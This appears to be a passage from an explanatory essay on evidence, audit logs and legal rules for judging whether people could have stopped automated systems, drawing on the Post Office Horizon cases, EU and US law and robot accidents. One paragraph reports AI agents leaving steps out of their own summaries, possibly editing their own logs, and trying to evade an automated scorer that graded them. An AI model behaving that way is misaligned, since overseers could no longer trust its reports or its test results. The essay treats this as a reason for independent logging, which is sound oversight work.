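Hash chains make sealing easier, because the outsider needs only the fingerprints. But the fingerprint of a very short record can reveal its contents. If the record can only be "approved" or "refused", anyone can compute the fingerprint of each and see which one matches. The organisation can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before computing the fingerprint and keeping that number private.

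Privacy law may also require an organisation to delete personal data, but deleting an entry would break the chain. A common solution is to store the data separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain, so that deleting the data leaves the chain intact. After the deletion, the outsider can still verify that an entry existed at that time, but nobody can recover what was in it.

Security measures that keep out forgers can also keep out investigators. The hacker in the Benavides case told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening access to crash data, and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. Owners have good reasons to want their cars' data protected from strangers, but if only the manufacturer can read it, an outside investigator needs the manufacturer's cooperation or a court order.

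Records written by the system under investigation are the hardest to trust. An AI agent can write a fluent summary of its actions that leaves out a step, either by mistake or because it lost earlier instructions, as Yue's agent did. An agent with permission to edit files may also be able to edit its log. This is a reasonable worry because Perez recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents tried to evade the automated scorer grading them.

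Qin and colleagues argue that safety rules are hard to audit when developers bury them in an agent's prompts and code, which is one reason they put monitoring in a separate layer between the agent and the robot. A log written in that layer records the commands that passed through it, regardless of what the agent reports. The agent's reports can still provide leads, such as a step missing from the separate log. An investigator should check which accounts had permission to write to or delete from each log at the time of the event, and whether the agent had the password to any of those accounts.

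## What to conclude when the evidence is incomplete

An investigator can check every log, clock and account permission and still be unable to tell whether anyone could have stopped the system. She still has to report something, but missing records alone don't show that people could have intervened or that they couldn't.

### Three findings

Suppose a bank's software sends a customer's savings to a fraudster at 2 p.m., and nobody can get the money back. The bank says that a clerk on its fraud desk could have cancelled the transfer. The investigator can reach one of three findings:

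- **Control was shown.** The clerk had permission to cancel, a clear warning reached her screen at 1.40, and the bank's systems obeyed another cancellation at 1.50.
- **Control was shown to be absent.** The warning reached her screen at 2.03, and nobody else at the bank had an earlier one.
- **Control was not shown.** The bank's software has overwritten that afternoon's warning log, so the warning may have come at 1.40 or at 2.03.

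To show that no one could have stopped the system, the investigator has to show that everyone who might have stepped in, not just the clerk, lacked at least one of authority, time or a working stop. If a cut cable had disabled every cancel button in the building, the investigator could show this without the missing warning log.

If the log is missing, writing that "there is no evidence that anyone could have stopped the transfer" may lead readers to conclude that nobody could. The bank might then pay for faster warnings when its warnings were already fast enough and it needed to keep its logs for longer. Readers would also have no reason to look for a backup of the log, which could still show whether someone could have stopped the transfer.

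Treating missing evidence of control as proof that people lacked it causes a larger error when someone adds up cases. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 incidents and finds that people had control in 20 and lacked it in 30, but cannot tell in the other 50. If the regulator counts those 50 as incidents without control, it will report that people lacked control in 80. The evidence supports only a figure between 30 and 80.

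The number of cases that end up as "not shown" also depends on the standard of proof. If the evidence suggests a 68 per cent chance that a stop would have worked, a civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities can treat it as proved, while an investigator who wants to be 95 per cent sure has to leave the question open. Courts can't leave it open because one side has to win, so they need rules about who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. An accident board usually doesn't need such rules, but it may copy a court's answer by mistake.

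### Three rules for a missing record

Suppose a robot arm in a factory crushes a worker's hand. The company says its supervisor had time to stop the arm, but the log that would show when the warning reached her is gone. In one version, an electrical fire destroyed the server that night, although the company had maintained it properly. In the other, a manager erased the log the next morning.

Under the "absence rule" in the LUMINA-30 criteria, a reviewer who can't confirm a required condition classifies the case as not demonstrating effective refusal. The rule expressly does not establish legal liability, intent or a technical defect. The criteria also bar anyone from using missing, overwritten, anonymous or unauditable records to claim that refusal was possible. The best argument for this approach is that the organisation making the claim chose the system and could have arranged to keep the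 evidence. The approach also means the reviewer doesn't have to guess at anyone's motives.

A court could presume that the system and the people working with it functioned normally, but this presumption is less reliable when harm has occurred. Most machines work most of the time, and trials would become very slow if someone had to prove the soundness of every till, telephone and camera. However, investigators see only the occasions when something went wrong. Suppose a stop is broken in 1 per cent of emergencies, and harm always follows. When the stop works, harm still follows in 2 per cent of emergencies because nobody uses it in time. Out of 10,000 emergencies, 100 are harmful because of a broken stop and 198 are harmful despite a working one. The stop was therefore broken in about a third of the cases that reach an investigator.

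The presumption of normal functioning also can't hold for everything at once. If the warning, the stop and the supervisor had all functioned normally, the arm would probably not have crushed anyone's hand. A court that keeps presuming that the machine worked will therefore tend to conclude that the supervisor failed.

Under a third rule, the court assumes that the missing record would have hurt the party that should have kept it (an *adverse inference*). This removes the benefit of destroying evidence and spares a party that lost it innocently, but it is hard to decide whether the record was destroyed deliberately or lost innocently.

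| Rule | Fire destroys the log | Manager erases the log |
|---|---|---|
| Treat control as not demonstrated | The company's claim fails, but nobody is blamed | The result is the same, so the manager gains if the log would have proved that the warning came too late |
| Presume normal working | The company's claim stands without any record | The claim stands, and the manager has removed the evidence against it |
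| Adverse inference against whoever should have kept the record | No inference, so the question stays open | The court can assume that the warning came too late |

An investigator should start by treating people's ability to stop the system as "not shown", and should treat deliberate deletion of records as evidence against the party responsible. Presuming that a part worked normally seems defensible only if someone tested it recently and nothing in the event gives reason to doubt it. Drawing an adverse inference from a deletion still needs care outside a courtroom, because a manager may have erased a log to hide something unrelated, such as a skipped inspection. The investigator should therefore report the deletion as a fact and state her inference separately.

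### Disclosure under the EU's product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage that defective products, including software, cause to people. Under a correction published in May 2026, it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

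The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must require the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has (Article 9). Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose this evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, but the defendant may rebut that presumption (Article 10).

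If the injured worker sued the robot's manufacturer and it refused to hand over a log it held, she would not have to prove why it refused. Her position is weaker if the log burned, because a destroyed record is no longer at anyone's disposal. It is also weaker if the factory holds the log and she is suing only the manufacturer. The text doesn't specify whether a defendant who destroyed the record on purpose has failed to disclose it, so courts may have to decide.

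Article 10 requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely. The worker would still need some evidence, perhaps from another robot of the same model, but less than the usual standard requires.

Breaching a mandatory safety requirement also raises the presumption if the requirement is meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a missing stop function might count as such a breach. Whether a missing logging function would count is less clear, because logs mainly help people understand an injury afterwards.

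These presumptions concern only defects and their effects. A robot can be defective even though an alert supervisor had plenty of time to halt it, so an investigator can't infer from a presumed defect that people had no control. The directive also covers only death, injury, and damage to property or to data that people do not use professionally. Someone who lost only money because software wrongly refused her a benefit couldn't use the directive.

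### Intent under US Rule 37(e)

The current version of Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has governed lost electronic records in American federal courts since December 2015. It applies when a party to a current or foreseeable lawsuit should have preserved a record for the case but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps. The record must also be impossible to restore or replace, so the rule would not cover data that turns up elsewhere, as the Tesla snapshot did in the Benavides case.

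If losing the record harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge may presume that the record was unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. Allman (2024) calls this a requirement of "specific intent".

Before 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether negligence was enough to justify inferring that a lost file was damaging. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in *Judicature*, five of them had accepted that it could be, at least in some circumstances. The stricter test, which requires intent, is logically sound. A careless company loses helpful files as easily as damaging ones, so its carelessness reveals little about what a lost file contained. But someone who destroys a file to keep it from an opponent presumably expected it to do damage.

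But the change covers only electronic records, a distinction that seems hard to justify. In a court that used to accept negligence as grounds for an adverse inference, a factory could still face one for carelessly losing a paper logbook, but not for carelessly losing the same entries from a server.

Proving intent can be difficult even when a person deleted the data. In *BORUM et al v. BRENTWOOD VILLAGE, LLC et al* (2019), a case in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, an employee of One DC, an organisation on the claimants' side, had deleted relevant data after the lawsuit began. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss One DC from the case. The judge awarded them some of their costs but did not find that One DC had intended to deprive them of the data.

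Routine deletion can destroy evidence without anyone being legally at fault. *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC et al* (US District Court for the District of Arizona, 2022) explains that a party is at fault only if it fails to preserve evidence after its duty to do so has begun. A company whose robot has just crushed someone's hand should expect a claim, so it already has that duty. An insurer whose software has refused a thousand treatments may have no reason to expect a claim from a particular patient. If its system erases logs after 30 days and she complains after 60, Rule 37(e) may give her no remedy for the lost logs.

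An investigator who isn't bound by the rule can still report that the insurer chose to keep its logs for less time than patients usually take to complain. That choice would not prove what the missing log contained, but the insurer could hardly rely on that log to show that a doctor had been in control.

### The English presumption and the Post Office

For much of the 1980s and 1990s, English prosecutors who wanted to use a computer record had to prove that the computer had been operating properly. In 1995, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on dropping this requirement. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* reports that the Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, supported the change and called the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint".

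Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, with effect from 2000. Criminal courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, says the classic wording of this presumption refers to "mechanical instruments", which include computers. The equivalent requirement in civil courts ended in 1995, but according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), nothing replaced it in those courts.

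At about the same time, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system for its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and it prosecuted many of them. Mayer Brown cites a reported total of more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015. In 2019 subpostmasters won a High Court case about Horizon's faults, and Parliament later overturned hundreds of convictions.

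Accounts differ on how much the presumption contributed. Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* states that the Post Office relied on it in those prosecutions. A writer quoted in ArnoldIT's *The UK, the Postal Operation, and Computers* (2025) says that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody ever cited it in a case involving a subpostmaster. Both accounts could be true, because the presumption helps a prosecutor even if nobody cites it. The prosecutor can leave out proof that the computer worked, and the defendant then has to find evidence that it didn't.

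The government puts more weight on how the Post Office behaved. In the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, it attributed the injustices to deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, and argued that changing the presumption could not protect courts from parties who mislead them. No rule of evidence can stop someone determined to lie, but a prosecutor has good reason not to look for faults when only he has access to the data that would rebut a presumption. If prosecutors had been required to prove that Horizon worked, they would have needed a witness to testify to that, and the defence could have questioned the witness.

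Nobody in the original trials had shown, in the sense used above, that Horizon was reliable. The presumption let courts treat its reliability as shown anyway, which harmed the subpostmasters.

Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice took evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. On 10 March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing it in an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Courts would still have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but they would have had to be reasonably satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. The exception for unchallenged evidence would have dealt with much of the worry about delay, since few people dispute evidence such as the time on a text message.

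Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, got the impression from a meeting with the minister that she preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules. He also reported her as saying that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires formal tests of a system before courts rely on its output. Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could challenge a system without proper access to it, a problem the amendment alone would not have solved. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026.

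The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's (2026) agenda for 1 May included an item on computer evidence, which concerned encouraging compliance with admissibility conditions already in statute. That is much narrower than ending the presumption about computers. In June the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that was a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so if the same reasoning applies, the committee could require prosecutors to disclose more about a system but could not abolish the presumption.

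Old cases are harder still, because the records may no longer exist. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used Capture, a program supplied on floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office had at first said it had no information about Capture, so campaigners pieced together how it worked. The Post Office then opposed the first Capture appeal, which was brought on behalf of a woman who had already died. In June 2026, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

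### Why the nearest person gets the blame

The subpostmasters were the people closest to a system they could neither inspect nor correct. They fit Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure and so protects the system's owners.

In a 2019 passage quoted in The Straits Times, Elish wrote that an operator can end up taking the blame for a system's failure "accidentally or intentionally". A company may put a clerk in front of an "approve" button so that it has someone to blame. Perhaps more often, nobody plans it. The log shows the operator's name and the time of the accident, but the decisions that left her four seconds to respond were made in many meetings over several years.

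An old doctrine in accident law can lead to a similar result. In nineteenth-century England, an injured person who had been careless usually recovered nothing, even if someone else had been careless too. The courts made an exception in *Davies v Mann* (1842), where a man had left his donkey on a road with its forefeet tied and a wagon ran it over. He recovered his loss because the driver could still have avoided the donkey with ordinary care. American courts called this principle *last clear chance*.

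Holding the person who had the last chance to prevent the harm responsible has some appeal, because that person often knows most about the danger. But automated systems commonly leave the last chance to the operator, even when many other people had earlier and better ones. If the law put the entire loss on the last person, a manufacturer could avoid liability by adding a stop button and assigning someone to press it.

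A court faced part of this problem in *British Columbia Electric Railway v Loach* (1916). A railway driver saw a cart on a level crossing and braked, but the brakes were defective and the train killed a man in the cart. With sound brakes, it would have stopped in time. The man had been careless in going onto the crossing, and the company argued that it had no later chance to save him. The court held the company liable because it had removed that chance by sending the train out with bad brakes. On these facts, an investigator of an automated system would find that the driver could not stop the train in time and that the company had caused this.

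England and most American states now divide damages according to each party's share of the fault, so last clear chance matters much less. Article 13 of the EU's directive protects victims further by not reducing a manufacturer's liability to them when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. The jury in the Benavides case held Tesla only partly responsible. If the same crash came under the directive and the court found the car defective, Tesla could not reduce what it owed the victims because the driver was also at fault, although national law might let it recover some of the money from him.

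### Whether strict proof makes scapegoats

A union that represents operators might object to this kind of verification. If investigators certify that a named person had the authority, the time and a working stop, her employer can use that finding to blame her for the harm. The stricter the test, the more convincing that argument will look. Employers might also design jobs to pass the test, keeping detailed logs of what operators do and very few of what designers do.

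These dangers are real, but operators already get blamed under looser standards, which let an employer say that a human was in the loop without proving that she had time to read the warning. A strict test would require that proof. If a supervisor's warning arrived after the robot had started its final movement, the inquiry would find that she could not have prevented the injury, and her employer could no longer answer by saying that she had approved the action.

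The reply depends on applying the same test to every party. Suppose the robot's log is missing, and the company cites its supervisor as a safeguard while a prosecutor accuses her of failing to act. Both claims assume that she could have stopped the arm. The missing log leaves this unproved, so the company can't use her to defend its design, nor can the prosecutor use the company's lost record to convict her. If the investigator reported only that "control was not shown", a careless reader could still take it as criticism of the supervisor. The investigator should therefore also state whose job it was to keep the log.

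Even when the evidence is complete, proof that someone could have stopped the system does not settle who was at fault. An operator with two alarms on her screen may be blameless if she reasonably dealt with the wrong one first, although she had time to stop the machine that did the damage. Another operator may have been unable to stop anything in the last minute through his own fault, because he had silenced the alarm an hour earlier.

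Several people can also share the fault for an event that one of them could have stopped. In the Tempe crash, a finding that the operator could have stopped the car is relevant to her share of the blame, but it doesn't reduce Uber's responsibility for leaving her as the only safeguard.
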